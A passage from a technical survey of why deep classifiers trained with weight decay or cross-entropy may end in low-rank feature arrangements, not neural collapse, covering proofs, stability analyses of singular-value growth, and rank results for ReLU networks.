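| $L=3$ | 1.06 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| $L=4$ | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| $L=5$ | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

At $L=3$ the advantage fades as the number of classes grows. Súkeník and colleagues describe the gap between the two losses as large for $L=3$ and many classes, which is hard to reconcile with these formulas. Any large gap at $L=3$ probably comes from other low-rank solutions.

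In their experiments, collapse was also suboptimal over a wider range than the theorem covers. At $L\ge4$, gradient descent found low-rank solutions with lower loss than collapse for every $K\ge3$. At $L=3$, it did so only from $K=7$, where the difference in loss was extremely small. At $L=3$ and $K=6$, the low-rank solutions it found had losses slightly higher than that of collapse or equal to it to four decimal places.

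With four classes and $L=4$, gradient descent found a solution whose graph is a square, with one class for each side. Each class mean has a positive inner product with the means for the two adjacent sides and is orthogonal to the mean for the opposite side. The means for one pair of opposite sides have the same sum as the means for the other pair, so the rank is 3 instead of 4.

### Why features still shrink to their class means

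The class means are arranged differently in the graph solution than in neural collapse, but all examples of a class still have the same features. Differences in features within a class do not help to fit the labels, because all its examples have the same label. Súkeník and colleagues proved that, for any number of layers and classes, these differences are zero in the last hidden layer at every global optimum.

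The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at some optimum two examples of class 1 have different last hidden features, $x$ and $y$. Keeping one example per class gives two smaller problems that differ only in which of these two examples represents class 1. Restricting the original solution to each problem gives two smaller solutions with the same weight matrices. If the penalty on the features is multiplied by $n$, both must be optimal, because copying a better small solution $n$ times would improve the original.

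At an optimum, the gradient of the loss with respect to $W_L$ is zero. Both small problems have the same $W_L$, and the features of all the other classes contribute equally to the two gradients. What remains is

$$(W_Lx-e_1)\,x^\top=(W_Ly-e_1)\,y^\top,$$

where $e_1$ is the one-hot label of class 1. The vectors in brackets are the errors of the network on the two examples. They cannot be zero, because with weight decay a slightly smaller feature vector always improves on an exact fit. The two sides are therefore matrices of rank 1, and they can be equal only if $x$ and $y$ lie on the same line.

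That leaves the case in which one is a positive multiple of the other. Since the layers have no biases, scaling the free features by a positive number scales all the later features by the same number. Along this ray, the loss is a quadratic function of the scale with a single minimum. Both examples must be at this minimum, so $x$ and $y$ are equal, which contradicts the assumption.

The same argument does not work for earlier layers, because their weight matrices have a ReLU after them. The ReLU has no derivative at zero, so an optimum need not be a point where the gradient vanishes. Súkeník and colleagues therefore proved an approximate version, in which a smooth function replaces the ReLU. It agrees with the ReLU for inputs below 0 and above some small $\epsilon$. At a global optimum of this smoothed model, examples that share a class may still have slightly different features, but in every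 layer the gap between them is no larger than

$$\frac{6\,\epsilon}{\bar\lambda\,(L+1)^{L+1/2}}\sqrt{\frac Dn},$$

where $D$ is the largest layer width and $\bar\lambda$ is the product of all $L+1$ penalty strengths. This theorem requires each strength to be at most $1/(L+1)$.

The bound goes to zero with $\epsilon$, but its constant can be very large. With four layers of width 30, 50 examples per class and every penalty set to 0.004, $\bar\lambda$ is about $10^{-12}$ and the bound is about $3\times10^9\,\epsilon$. To guarantee a distance below 0.01, the smooth function would have to match the ReLU everywhere except on an interval about $3\times10^{-12}$ wide.

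For the ReLU itself, some optimum always has identical features within each class in every layer, because copying the features of one example in an optimal solution to the rest of its class gives another optimum. It has not been proved that every optimum has this property in the earlier layers, but none of the experiments ended in a solution without it.

### What gradient descent finds in the model

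To see which solutions gradient descent reaches, Súkeník and colleagues trained the deep UFM with ten classes, 50 examples per class, $L=4$ and layers 30 units wide. They set all the penalties to 0.004 and the learning rate to 0.5.

For these settings, the formulas in the proof give a loss of about 0.215 for collapse and 0.175 for the graph solution. About four fifths of the difference comes from lower penalties on the features and the first three weight matrices. Over ten runs, gradient descent reached an average loss lower than collapse and close to the graph solution. The features converged toward their class means in all layers, most clearly in the last ones. Within each run, the intermediate layers all had the same rank, which was between 5 and 8. In a few runs, the inner products between the class means matched those of the graph solution.

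The inputs to each intermediate ReLU were non-negative, as in the construction, so only the last ReLU changed its input. This supports the heuristic that most of a ReLU network can act like a linear one and that the Schatten argument therefore still applies.

With two classes or with $L=2$, training ended in collapse regardless of the other settings, consistent with the earlier optimality results. With more classes or more layers, low-rank solutions became more common and collapse was hard to find. Width and the strength of weight decay also affected which solution gradient descent reached, although neither changes the theorem's conclusion once the layers are wide enough.

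In models with up to five layers and about thirty classes, the rank typically stayed constant through the intermediate layers and jumped to $K$ at the last ReLU. In larger models, the rank was low in the first few layers and then grew more gradually over the last couple, where more than one ReLU was active.

The clearest example had 15 classes, $L=7$, and weight decay of 0.0025. The early layers had rank 3, whereas the graph solution would have rank 6. In the sixth layer, three singular values dominated, and the others were small but not zero. Súkeník and colleagues trained this model for 200,000 steps and could not tell whether the small values would disappear with longer training, so the measured rank of the later layers is somewhat uncertain.

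### Better solutions than the graph

The theorem shows that collapse is not optimal, but it does not show that the graph solution is optimal. With $L=4$ and either 6 or 15 classes, gradient descent found solutions with slightly lower loss than the graph solution. They resemble it but have different values before the last ReLU.

Garrod and Keating describe the graph construction as an isolated better solution. They also point out that the 2024 paper does not analyse whether collapse or the low-rank solutions are local minima. Their own counterexample, for cross-entropy and linear layers, is simpler. It groups an even number of classes into pairs, and within each pair the two classes have opposite logits:

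$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Logits between different pairs are zero, and each pair adds one direction, so the rank is $K/2$. This rank is also 5 for ten classes, but it grows much faster than $\sqrt{2K}$. Súkeník and colleagues expect their graph construction to beat collapse under cross-entropy too, though they proved it only for squared error. For cross-entropy and linear layers, Garrod and colleagues later proved that collapse can be suboptimal even without weight decay.

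A ReLU can also recover all the labels from a matrix of rank lower than $r$. *Accelerated Algorithms for Nonlinear Matrix Decomposition with the ReLU function* (Seraghiti, Awari and colleagues, 2023) cites a result by Saul that a matrix of rank 3 is enough for an identity matrix of any size. One way to see this is to place $K$ unit vectors evenly around a circle, take all their inner products and subtract $\cos(2\pi/K)$ from every entry. The diagonal entries are then positive, the entries for neighbouring vectors are zero, and all the others are negative, so only the diagonal remains after the ReLU. The matrix of inner products has rank 2, and subtracting the constant adds at most one to the rank.

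The drawback is again crowding. For ten classes, the diagonal entries are only $1-\cos 36^\circ\approx0.19$, so the whole matrix has to be about five times larger to produce an identity matrix. Its three singular values are then 26, 26 and 42. The graph solution has five singular values before the last ReLU, one equal to 2 and four equal to 3. In the simplified network that keeps only the last ReLU, the Schatten sum $\sum_i\sigma_i^{2/L}$ compares their penalties:

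| | Rank before the last ReLU | $L=4$ | $L=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 3 | 16.7 | 6.0 |
| Graph solution | 5 | 8.3 | 6.1 |
| Collapse | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With four layers, the circle has a much higher penalty than collapse. With ten layers, its penalty is slightly lower than the graph solution's, although the graph solution allows a somewhat better fit.

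## How singular values separate during training

Whether gradient descent ends in collapse or in a low-rank arrangement depends on how the singular values of the product grow from their small starting values. With enough layers, larger singular values also grow proportionally faster, so a small initial difference between them can become a difference in rank.

### The nuclear-norm conjecture

Researchers first studied this effect in matrix completion, which means filling in the missing entries of a matrix. Infinitely many matrices fit the observed entries. One approach writes the unknown matrix as a product $W_2W_1$ and runs gradient descent on the squared error, starting near zero and without any penalty. The result tends to have low rank even when the factors are wide enough to allow any rank. In 2017 Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that, with small enough steps and initial values close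 enough to zero, gradient descent finds the fitting matrix with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values). Weight decay on the two factors would minimise the same quantity.

If this pattern continued, a product of $N$ factors would minimise the Schatten sum $\sum_i\sigma_i^{2/N}$. Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, showed that it does not always do so. They took a theorem that Gunasekar and colleagues had proved for two factors and extended it to any number. The theorem assumes that the matrices defining the measurements commute, and that every factor starts as a small multiple of the identity. Under these conditions, the limit has the smallest nuclear norm at every depth. In one of their examples, the measurements do not determine $\epsilon$ in the block

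$$\begin{pmatrix}1&\epsilon\\ \epsilon&1\end{pmatrix},$$

and gradient flow ends at $\epsilon=0$. The singular values are $1+\epsilon$ and $1-\epsilon$, so the nuclear norm is 2 for any $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. The Schatten sum for three factors, however, falls from 2 at $\epsilon=0$ to 1.59 at $\epsilon=1$, where the rank is 1. Gradient flow therefore ends at rank 2 although a rank-1 matrix fits equally well.

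This is consistent with the role of the Schatten sum under cross-entropy, which comes from the margin problem. With squared error and no penalty, training instead converges to a finite solution that depends on the initial weights.

Random starts led to different results from the identity start. Arora and colleagues completed $100\times100$ matrices of rank 5 and 10. With many observed entries, factorizations of every depth recovered the true matrix, and so did nuclear-norm minimisation. With few entries, the factorizations reached a lower effective rank and a higher nuclear norm than the solution the conjecture predicts. This effect was stronger with three factors than with two, while four gave almost the same results as three. Starting closer to zero lowered the effective rank further for two factors, which also counts against the conjecture.

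### Why large singular values grow faster

The effect of depth is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that $N$ positive factors all equal $w$, so that their product is $\sigma=w^N$. Under gradient flow on a loss $\ell(\sigma)$, each factor changes at the rate $-\ell'(\sigma)w^{N-1}$. Each factor's change affects the product through the other $N-1$ factors, which contributes another $w^{N-1}$. Adding up the $N$ contributions gives

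$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt}=-N\,\ell'(\sigma)\,w^{2N-2}=-N\,\ell'(\sigma)\,\sigma^{2-2/N}.$$

Arora and colleagues proved the matrix version for balanced factors. Each singular value $\sigma_r$ of the product, with singular vectors $u_r$ and $v_r$, follows

$$\frac{d\sigma_r}{dt}=N\,\sigma_r^{\,2-2/N}\,g_r,\qquad g_r=-\langle\nabla\ell(W),u_rv_r^\top\rangle,$$

where $g_r$ measures how quickly the loss would fall if $\sigma_r$ increased. With one factor, the exponent is 0 and the size of a singular value does not affect its growth. With two factors, growth is proportional to size. With three or more, the exponent exceeds 1, so even the relative growth rate increases with size.

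They illustrate the consequences with a single measurement and fixed singular vectors. Suppose that two singular values start at $10^{-6}$ and that $g_r$ is always 80% as large for the second as for the first. When the first reaches 1, the second has the following value:

| Factors $N$ | Second singular value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.00011 |
| 4 | 0.000025 |

With three factors, the second value can never exceed 125 times its starting value, however large the first becomes.

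If the loss has a finite minimum, the first direction stops growing once it fits its part of the data. The next direction can then grow quickly, so the rank increases one step at a time. Li, Luo and Lyu called this "greedy low-rank learning" in the title of a 2020 paper. Cao, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *A Dynamics Theory of Implicit Regularization in Deep Low-Rank Matrix Factorization*, observed it when using six factors to recover a rank-6 matrix from 30% of its entries. Six times, the loss stayed almost level and then dropped sharply. They used RMSProp, a variant of gradient descent that adapts its step size. Their theorem, which requires periodic increases in the learning rate, gives an upper bound on training time that is a multiple of the rank. This bound is consistent with one stage per rank but does not show that each stage adds exactly one direction.

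Later work found stronger evidence against norms as an explanation. Cohen, Menon and Veraszto (2022), in *Deep Linear Networks for Matrix Completion*, cite earlier experiments in which training approached low rank while the norms of the matrix grew without bound. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that three entries of a $2\times2$ matrix are known and $x$ is free:

$$\begin{pmatrix}x&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

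At $x=0$ both singular values are 1. At $x=10$ they are 10.1 and 0.1, so the effective rank falls from 2 to 1.06 while the nuclear norm rises from 2 to 10.2. A preference for low effective rank would send $x$ to infinity in every such case, whereas minimising any Schatten norm or quasi-norm would not.

Cohen and colleagues built examples with several low-rank solutions and found that training reached only some of them, so rank alone does not predict the outcome. They propose that training tends to reach regions of large volume, measured in the geometry that the layers induce on the product matrix. This volume diverges as singular values go to zero, which would explain the low rank, and it also differs between solutions of equal rank. The evidence that volume predicts the outcome comes from simulations of small matrices.

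### Two classes make every layer rank 1

With two classes and linear layers, the final rank does not depend on which singular values start larger. Ji and Telgarsky analysed this case in 2019 for a network with a single output whose sign decides the class. If gradient flow on the logistic loss (the two-class form of cross-entropy) separates the training data and the weights grow without bound, every normalised weight matrix approaches rank 1.

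The last matrix $W_L$ is a single row, so $W_L^\top W_L$ has rank 1. Gradient flow keeps

$$C=W_L^\top W_L-W_{L-1}W_{L-1}^\top$$

constant. Hence $W_{L-1}W_{L-1}^\top$ is a rank-1 matrix minus $C$, and its second eigenvalue can never exceed the spectral norm of $C$. This eigenvalue is the square of the second singular value of $W_{L-1}$. The same step works for the next matrix down, with that layer's own constant added to the bound. In every layer, then, the second singular value stays bounded while the largest grows without limit, and their ratio goes to zero.

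The result is the same for a network with two softmax outputs. Each example's labels and softmax outputs both sum to 1, so the gradient never changes the sum of the two rows of $W_L$. As the weights grow, this fixed sum becomes negligible and the rows become opposite.

With $K$ classes, the argument shows only that the $K$-th singular value stays bounded. Up to $K-1$ singular values may still grow, so both collapse and the low-rank alternatives remain possible. Arora and colleagues note that earlier studies of single-output linear networks had found the same bias at every depth. In such networks, the product of the weight matrices is a single row vector, so its rank is at most one regardless of depth.

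### A start that keeps the singular vectors fixed

Exact solutions have long existed for linear networks trained with squared error. If the singular vectors of the weights start aligned with those of the labels, they stay aligned, and each singular value follows its own S-shaped curve during training. Under cross-entropy, however, the gradient contains the softmax outputs, and applying softmax to a matrix usually changes its singular vectors.

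The Hadamard initialization that Garrod and colleagues used in 2025 for $L=1$ avoids this problem. For four classes it is built from the matrix

$$\Phi=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&-1&1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\1&-1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Every column after the first splits the classes into two equal halves. The second column, for example, puts classes 1 and 3 on one side and classes 2 and 4 on the other. If the columns of $\Phi$ supply the singular vectors, the class-mean logits always have the form

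$$\begin{pmatrix}z_0&z_1&z_2&z_3\\z_1&z_0&z_3&z_2\\z_2&z_3&z_0&z_1\\z_3&z_2&z_1&z_0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each column contains the same four numbers in a different order, so the softmax divides every column by the same total and preserves the pattern. The one-hot labels also have this pattern, and the columns of $\Phi$ are eigenvectors of every matrix that has it. The gradient therefore has the same singular vectors as the weights, and these vectors stay fixed.

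In 2026 Garrod and colleagues extended this construction to any number of linear layers. They assume that the layers start balanced. Let $a_i$ be the singular value of the logit matrix for split $i$, divided by $K\sqrt n$. With time rescaled as well, their equation is

$$\frac{da_i}{dt}=2q_i\,a_i^{\frac{2L}{L+1}},\qquad i=1,\dots,K-1.$$

Here $q_i$ is the total probability that the softmax gives to wrong classes on the other side of split $i$ from the correct class. The exponent is the same as in matrix factorization, because $2-2/N=2L/(L+1)$ when $N=L+1$. The first column of $\Phi$ adds the same constant to all logits, so its singular value doesn't change or affect the others.

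In these units, the logit gap between two classes is twice the sum of the $a_i$ over the splits that separate them. Collapse corresponds to equal $a_i$ for all $K-1$ splits, but a few splits are enough to classify every example. Each split divides the classes into two groups, so four splits can distinguish sixteen classes, and the lowest possible rank from this start is $\log_2K$.

### From a small difference to a large one

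Near zero, all classes have a probability of about $1/K$, and half of them lie across any given split. Every $q_i$ is then close to $1/2$, and the equation reduces to

$$\frac{da_i}{dt}\approx a_i^{\frac{2L}{L+1}}(1-a_i).$$

For $L=3$ the exponent is $3/2$. If we drop the factor $1-a_i$, which is close to 1, the solution is

$$a_i(t)^{-1/2}=a_i(0)^{-1/2}-\frac t2.$$

Two singular values that start at 0.02 and 0.01 have inverse square roots of 7.07 and 10. When the larger singular value reaches 0.08, both inverse square roots have fallen by 3.54. The smaller singular value then has an inverse square root of 6.46, so it equals 0.024. The ratio of the larger singular value to the smaller has grown from 2 to 3.3.

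The same calculation for other depths gives:

| $L$ | Exponent | Smaller value when the larger reaches 0.08 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.040 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.028 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.024 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 0.018 | 4.4 |

At $L=1$ the leading term leaves the ratio unchanged, but the factor $1-a_i$ slows the larger value slightly more, so the ratio falls to 1.94. The ratio between small unequal singular values therefore shrinks with one weight matrix and grows with two or more. Garrod and colleagues call this growth a "rich-get-richer" effect.

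Singular values have more time to separate when they start smaller. If the two values at $L=3$ start at 0.0002 and 0.0001, their ratio still starts at 2 but reaches 86 by the time the larger one is 0.08.

### When collapse is unstable

If all the singular values are exactly equal, they remain equal at any depth. What matters is whether a small deviation grows. Write $a_i=\mu(1+\epsilon_i)$, where $\mu$ is the average and the $\epsilon_i$ are small. Two effects then compete:

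- A singular value that is larger by a fraction $\epsilon_i$ grows faster by a fraction $\frac{2L}{L+1}\epsilon_i$ because of its size.
- It also grows more slowly by a fraction $\mu\epsilon_i$, because its split has already removed more of the errors it can remove.

To keep its lead constant, it would have to grow faster by exactly $\epsilon_i$. The lead therefore changes in proportion to

$$\Big(\frac{2L}{L+1}-\mu-1\Big)\epsilon_i=\Big(\frac{L-1}{L+1}-\mu\Big)\epsilon_i.$$

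Garrod and colleagues' theorem follows from the sign of this expression. The collapse direction is unstable while

$$\sum_i a_i<(K-1)\frac{L-1}{L+1},$$

and stable above this threshold. For $L=1$ the threshold is zero, so collapse is stable throughout training.

For sixteen classes, the threshold is 5 at $L=2$ and 10 at $L=5$. These sums correspond to confident predictions. Under collapse, every logit gap equals $K\mu$, which is 5.3 at the first threshold and 10.7 at the second, so the softmax gives the correct class a probability of 0.93 at $L=2$ and 0.9997 at $L=5$. The instability can therefore last until well after the network classifies every training example correctly, although any drift is very slow by then.

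Low-rank directions can also be stable, such as Garrod and Keating's paired arrangement, which uses only $K/2$ of the splits, all with equal weight. The proof shows that this direction is stable for $L>1$ once each of its nonzero singular values exceeds $(L-1)/(L+1)$. With sixteen classes and $L=2$, the paired arrangement is therefore stable once its singular values sum to more than 2.7, while collapse is stable only once its singular values sum to more than 5.

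### Why an early lead can last

Collapse becomes stable as the logits grow, but this does not pull every low-rank solution back to it. Dividing the equation by $a_i$ gives the relative growth rate:

$$\frac{d\log a_i}{dt}=2q_i\,a_i^{\frac{L-1}{L+1}}.$$

At $L=3$, a singular value of 0.0001 has a relative growth rate 100 times lower than a singular value of 1 with the same $q_i$. It could catch up only if its split had far more error left to remove. But once the other splits separate all the classes, little error remains in any split. The $q_i$ shrink exponentially as the logit gaps widen, so raising every gap from 10 to 20 slows training by a factor of about 22,000.

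Garrod and colleagues made this precise for starts with only two different values, a larger one $\gamma$ for $K/2$ of the splits and a smaller one $\delta$ for the rest. For $L>1$, the ratio $\gamma/\delta$ grows throughout training if it starts above

$$\Big(\frac{K}{K-2}\Big)^{\frac{L+1}{L-1}}.$$

At $L=2$, this bound is 8 for four classes, 1.49 for sixteen and 1.10 for sixty-four. Adding layers also lowers it, to 1.22 for sixteen classes at $L=5$. With many classes, a lead of a few percent to a few tens of percent is therefore enough for training to end in the paired arrangement. The condition does not depend on the overall size of the singular values, so it also applies where collapse is stable. In that case, training reaches collapse only from starting points already close to it.

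The proof that training at $L=1$ always reaches collapse from this kind of start measures distance by a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $\hat a_i$ is the share of singular value $i$ in the total, the divergence is

$$-\log(K-1)-\frac1{K-1}\sum_i\log\hat a_i.$$

This measure is zero under collapse and becomes infinite when any share goes to zero. At $L=1$ it falls throughout training, so every start with positive singular values must end in collapse. For $L>1$ it can grow without limit, as it does for the two-value starts above. The ordinary distance between the normalised logit matrices stays finite in both cases.

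The divergence grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the shares and because training itself slows down. Even at $L=1$, training from an unfavourable start can stay near a non-collapsed saddle point for an arbitrarily long time. A low rank measured after a finite run is therefore hard to interpret, because it could be temporary at $L=1$ but may be the limit with more layers.

### What the simulations add

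Garrod and colleagues also solved the equation numerically for sixteen classes. In one run with $L=2$, the initial singular values were random and summed to 0.001. Their sum stayed small until about time 50, when a few singular values already dominated, and the run ended at low rank.

The effect of depth was tested with starting values drawn between 0.5 and 1 and rescaled to the same sum. The effective rank, averaged over ten runs, was 15 at $L=1$, the value for collapse, and fell with each added layer towards 4, the minimum for this kind of start. At $L=3$, larger starting values led to higher final ranks, as expected from the rich-get-richer effect.

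These results come from a very special initialization, which requires the number of classes to be a power of two and the layers to be linear and exactly balanced. With eight or more classes, it also excludes some solutions, such as the rank-2 regular polygon. This restriction affects the stability results more than the instability result. One trajectory that leaves collapse is enough to show that collapse is unstable, but a direction that is stable against changes in the singular values might still be unstable when the singular vectors can rotate.

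Simulations suggest that the same mechanism also operates from ordinary random starts. In a run with ten classes, $L=3$, layers 100 units wide and small Gaussian weights, the singular vectors first rotated while the singular values barely changed. The larger singular values then grew faster than the rest, as they do from a Hadamard start, and the run ended at low rank. Garrod and colleagues show one such run and report that the others behaved similarly. In very wide networks, however, singular values grow almost equally at first from random weights, which favours collapse.

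### Finite steps in place of gradient flow

All of these equations describe infinitesimal steps. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (Bartolomaeus and Rauhut, 2026) studies the effect of finite steps when every weight matrix is diagonal and the loss is squared error. Such a network multiplies each input coordinate by a product of $N$ numbers, and these products correspond to the singular values of a network whose singular vectors are fixed.

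They proved that gradient descent converges to the solution that gradient flow would reach from a slightly different start. For $N>2$ equal positive factors, a product that starts at $\beta$ behaves as if it had started at $\tilde\beta$, where

$$\tilde\beta^{-\frac{N-2}{N}}=\beta^{-\frac{N-2}{N}}+\delta.$$

The correction vector has one entry $\delta$ for each product, and its size is at most proportional to the largest step size. Earlier results for deep diagonal networks needed exponentially small steps. The new bound, however, contains a factor of $N^4$, so it weakens with depth.

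The proof also shows that every step pushes the correction in the same direction, so $\delta$ is positive and the effective start is smaller. With four factors and $\delta=1$, for example, a start of 0.01 acts like one of 0.0083. Smaller starts generally favour solutions with fewer large entries, the diagonal counterpart of low rank. But $\delta$ can differ between products, so finite steps may also change which products grow first.

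Bartolomaeus and Rauhut prove convergence to a finite solution that fits the data exactly. No such solution exists under cross-entropy, so their theorem does not show whether finite steps would move a deep classifier towards collapse or away from it.

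## General ReLU networks and mini-batch noise

In the deep UFM, the first features are free variables, whereas real networks compute them from data. Some theorems about real networks concern the rank of the weight matrices, others the rank of the features that a layer produces for the training examples, and others the rank of the whole function from inputs to outputs.

A weight matrix and the features that enter it can differ widely in rank. A matrix close to its random starting values has full rank, even if the features span only ten directions. Weight decay links the two ranks because, once training has converged, its penalty balances the gradient, so each weight matrix is a multiple of its gradient. One example's gradient is a column of error signals times the row of incoming features, so the weight matrix cannot have a higher rank than those features.

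### Two points that keep full rank

*Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks* (Timor, Vardi and Shamir, 2022) first studies a network with two hidden ReLU units, $W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x)$, without weight decay. The network has to map two inputs in the plane to two target vectors under squared error. If the targets are linearly independent, $W_2$ must have rank 2, so only $W_1$ can have a lower rank. In a linear network $W_1$ would also need rank 2, but in a ReLU network it can have rank 1. If the two units have opposite weight vectors, each can respond to exactly one input, and the second layer can then produce any two targets.

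Gradient flow does not find this solution when the inputs and targets are unit vectors, the inputs are between 90 and 180 degrees apart, and the weights start small. Timor and colleagues proved that under these conditions, if training reaches zero loss, $W_1$ has rank 2. A unit that responds to only one input receives a gradient only along that input, so its weight vector ends up pointing in roughly that input's direction. Since the inputs are less than 180 degrees apart, the two weight vectors cannot become exactly opposite.

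A second theorem shows that the result is often not close to rank 1. If the second layer starts at zero, the two weight vectors end with comparable lengths and an angle bounded away from 0 and 180 degrees, with a probability between 1/8 and 1/2 that depends on the angle between the inputs.

Their experiment used two inputs about 90.6 degrees apart, with one-hot vectors as targets. They ran three million small steps of full-batch gradient descent from 288 random starts. In 79 runs the loss fell below $10^{-4}$, and none of these had a stable rank near 1 in either layer. Many of the other runs probably failed because a hidden unit that is inactive for both inputs receives no gradient. More than 40% of random starts contain at least one such unit, and the network needs both of its hidden units to fit the targets.

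Weight decay would not favour rank 1 here either. If each unit's weight vector points along its own input, the network can fit the data with a total squared norm of 4, while opposite weight vectors need at least 5.6. With only two weight matrices, as in the Schatten identity for two factors, the pressure towards low rank is weak, so we can infer little about deep networks from this example.

### Deep networks with a single output

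For deep networks, Timor and colleagues proved a positive result about the weights. Suppose that a ReLU network with $N_0$ weight matrices and one non-negative output fits the data exactly, and that none of its matrices has a Frobenius norm above $B$. Suppose also that some input of length at most 1 has a target of at least 1. Among all networks with $N>N_0$ matrices that fit the data and are at least as wide, any one with the smallest total norm satisfies

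$$\frac1N\sum_{l=1}^N\frac{\|W_l\|_2}{\|W_l\|_F}\ \ge\ B^{-N_0/N}.$$

Each ratio on the left is one over the square root of a matrix's stable rank, so it equals 1 exactly when that matrix has rank 1. With $N_0=3$ and $B=5$, the bound is 0.62 for ten matrices, 0.85 for thirty and 0.95 for a hundred.

The proof extends the shallow network with layers of width 1, whose ReLUs can pass on its single non-negative output unchanged. Scaling the original matrices down and the new weights up preserves the output and brings every layer's Frobenius norm to at most $B^{N_0/N}$. At the optimum, all layers have equal Frobenius norms, which therefore cannot exceed this value. Their spectral norms must average at least 1, because otherwise the network could not turn an input of length 1 into an output of 1. Dividing this lower bound by the upper bound on the Frobenius norms gives the theorem.

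For two classes, the output must be able to take either sign, so the padding needs two units per layer because a ReLU blocks negative numbers. The bound then tends to $1/\sqrt2$ instead of 1, which corresponds to a stable rank of 2. This version applies to the smallest-norm network that achieves a margin of 1, which gradient flow is not guaranteed to reach.

Both theorems assume a single output and a global optimum, so they don't apply directly to classifiers with many classes. Padding layers added after the $K$ logits would have to pass on all $K$ values, and a layer that passes on $d$ numbers unchanged has a ratio of only $1/\sqrt d$.

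Le and Jegelka (2022), in *Training Invariances and the Low-Rank Phenomenon*, studied gradient flow, again with a single output. They showed that linear layers on top of a ReLU network approach rank 1, as in a fully linear network, if the norms of these layers grow without bound and the signs of the network's weights eventually stop changing. Between ReLU layers, the matrix $W_l^\top W_l-W_{l-1}W_{l-1}^\top$ generally changes during training, because different units are active for different examples. Gradient flow still conserves the difference between the squared norms of each unit's incoming and outgoing weights, but this is not enough to control the singular values.

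With weight decay, a global optimum is not necessary. For a single output and the logistic loss, Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2025), in *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks*, bound the same average at any stationary point, where the gradient of the penalised loss is zero:

$$\frac1N\sum_{l=1}^N\frac{\|W_l\|_2}{\|W_l\|_F}\ \ge\ \sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{g^{\,1/2-1/N}}},$$

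where $g$ is the training loss without the penalty. Depth has little effect on this bound, but the strength of weight decay matters a lot. With ten layers, $\lambda=0.005$ and a training loss of 0.1, the bound is 0.11. If all layers had the same ratio, it would allow a stable rank of up to 80, and with a tenth of the weight decay, up to 800.

### Many classes and clustered features

Zangrando, Deidda and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias*, obtained a result for any number of classes. Their argument also starts from the fact that the weights at a stationary point are a multiple of their gradient. Suppose some layer maps the training examples to only $K$ points, one for each class. The examples of a class then contribute the same gradient to any given later layer, so the total gradient of each later weight matrix has rank at most $K$, and so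 does the matrix.

If the features only cluster around $K$ points, later weight matrices are close to rank $K$. The distance to the nearest matrix of rank at most $K$ is no larger than

$$\frac{C}{\lambda}\times(\text{average squared distance of features and labels from their cluster centres}).$$

The error depends on the squared distance because deviations on opposite sides of a cluster centre cancel to first order. The constant $C$ measures how strongly the gradient curves as the features change. It depends on the trained weights, so the bound cannot be calculated before training.

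This theorem can explain why weight matrices hundreds of units wide have a rank of about $K$, but it cannot explain a lower rank, because neural collapse already has rank $K$ or $K-1$.

### The bottleneck rank of a function

The thin layers in the padding argument can go wherever the features need the fewest dimensions, not only at the end of the network. This idea leads to a notion of rank for nonlinear functions. In *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, Jacot (2022) defines the bottleneck rank of $f$ as the smallest $k$ for which $f=h\circ g$, where $g$ maps the inputs to $k$ numbers and $h$ maps those numbers to the outputs. Both maps must be continuous and piecewise linear, like the functions that ReLU networks compute.

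The Jacobian rank, a local alternative to the bottleneck rank, is the largest rank that the matrix of partial derivatives of $f$ has at any input. For linear functions, both equal the ordinary rank. They differ for the identity function on a circle. A circle is one-dimensional near each of its points, so the Jacobian rank is 1. But every continuous map from a circle to a line sends some distinct points to the same place, so the bottleneck rank is 2.

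Let $R_N(f)$ be the representation cost of $f$ for networks with $N$ weight matrices, measured as a total squared norm. Jacot proved that

$$\operatorname{Rank}_J(f)\ \le\ \lim_{N\to\infty}\frac{R_N(f)}N\ \le\ \operatorname{Rank}_{BN}(f).$$

For the upper bound, a fixed number of layers computes $g$, a fixed number computes $h$, and the layers between them pass on $k$ numbers unchanged. Each middle layer has a squared norm of $k$, so these layers make up most of the total as $N$ grows. Skip connections change this calculation because they can pass features on without using weights. The lower bound comes from the Schatten inequality. At any input, the Jacobian is a product of the $N$ weight matrices and diagonal matrices that switch units on or off, so $\sum_i\sigma_i^{2/N}$ for the Jacobian is at most $R_N(f)/N$. Jacot conjectures that the limit always equals the bottleneck rank.

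A function with bottleneck rank 1 can fit any finite training set, however many classes it has. The first map projects the inputs to different points on a line, and the second bends the line so that it passes through the required outputs. In a linear network, rank-1 logits can predict at most two classes. The logits of a ReLU network can have rank $K$ even when its function has bottleneck rank 1, because the bent line can turn in many directions. Low bottleneck rank therefore does not imply low-rank features in every layer.

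Because such a fit always exists, very deep networks at a global optimum under weight decay are approximately rank 1. Jacot showed that the optimal value of $R_N/N$ is at most $1+C/N$, where $C$ depends on the training data. This bound implies that the second singular value of the Jacobian is exponentially small in $N$, and that the features in at least one layer are close to rank 1.

In a classifier, a bottleneck rank of 1 also means that no three classes can meet at a point, since each point on a line borders at most two intervals. Jacot trained networks on four S-shaped classes in the plane. Three classes met at a point in networks with two layers but not in those with nine, and weight decay made little difference.

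### Why the rank does not always fall to 1

If the true relationship between inputs and outputs has a higher bottleneck rank, a rank-1 fit gets more expensive as the dataset grows. Jacot (2023), in *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features*, writes the representation cost as

$$R_N(f)=N\,R^{(0)}(f)+R^{(1)}(f)+\frac1N R^{(2)}(f)+\dots$$

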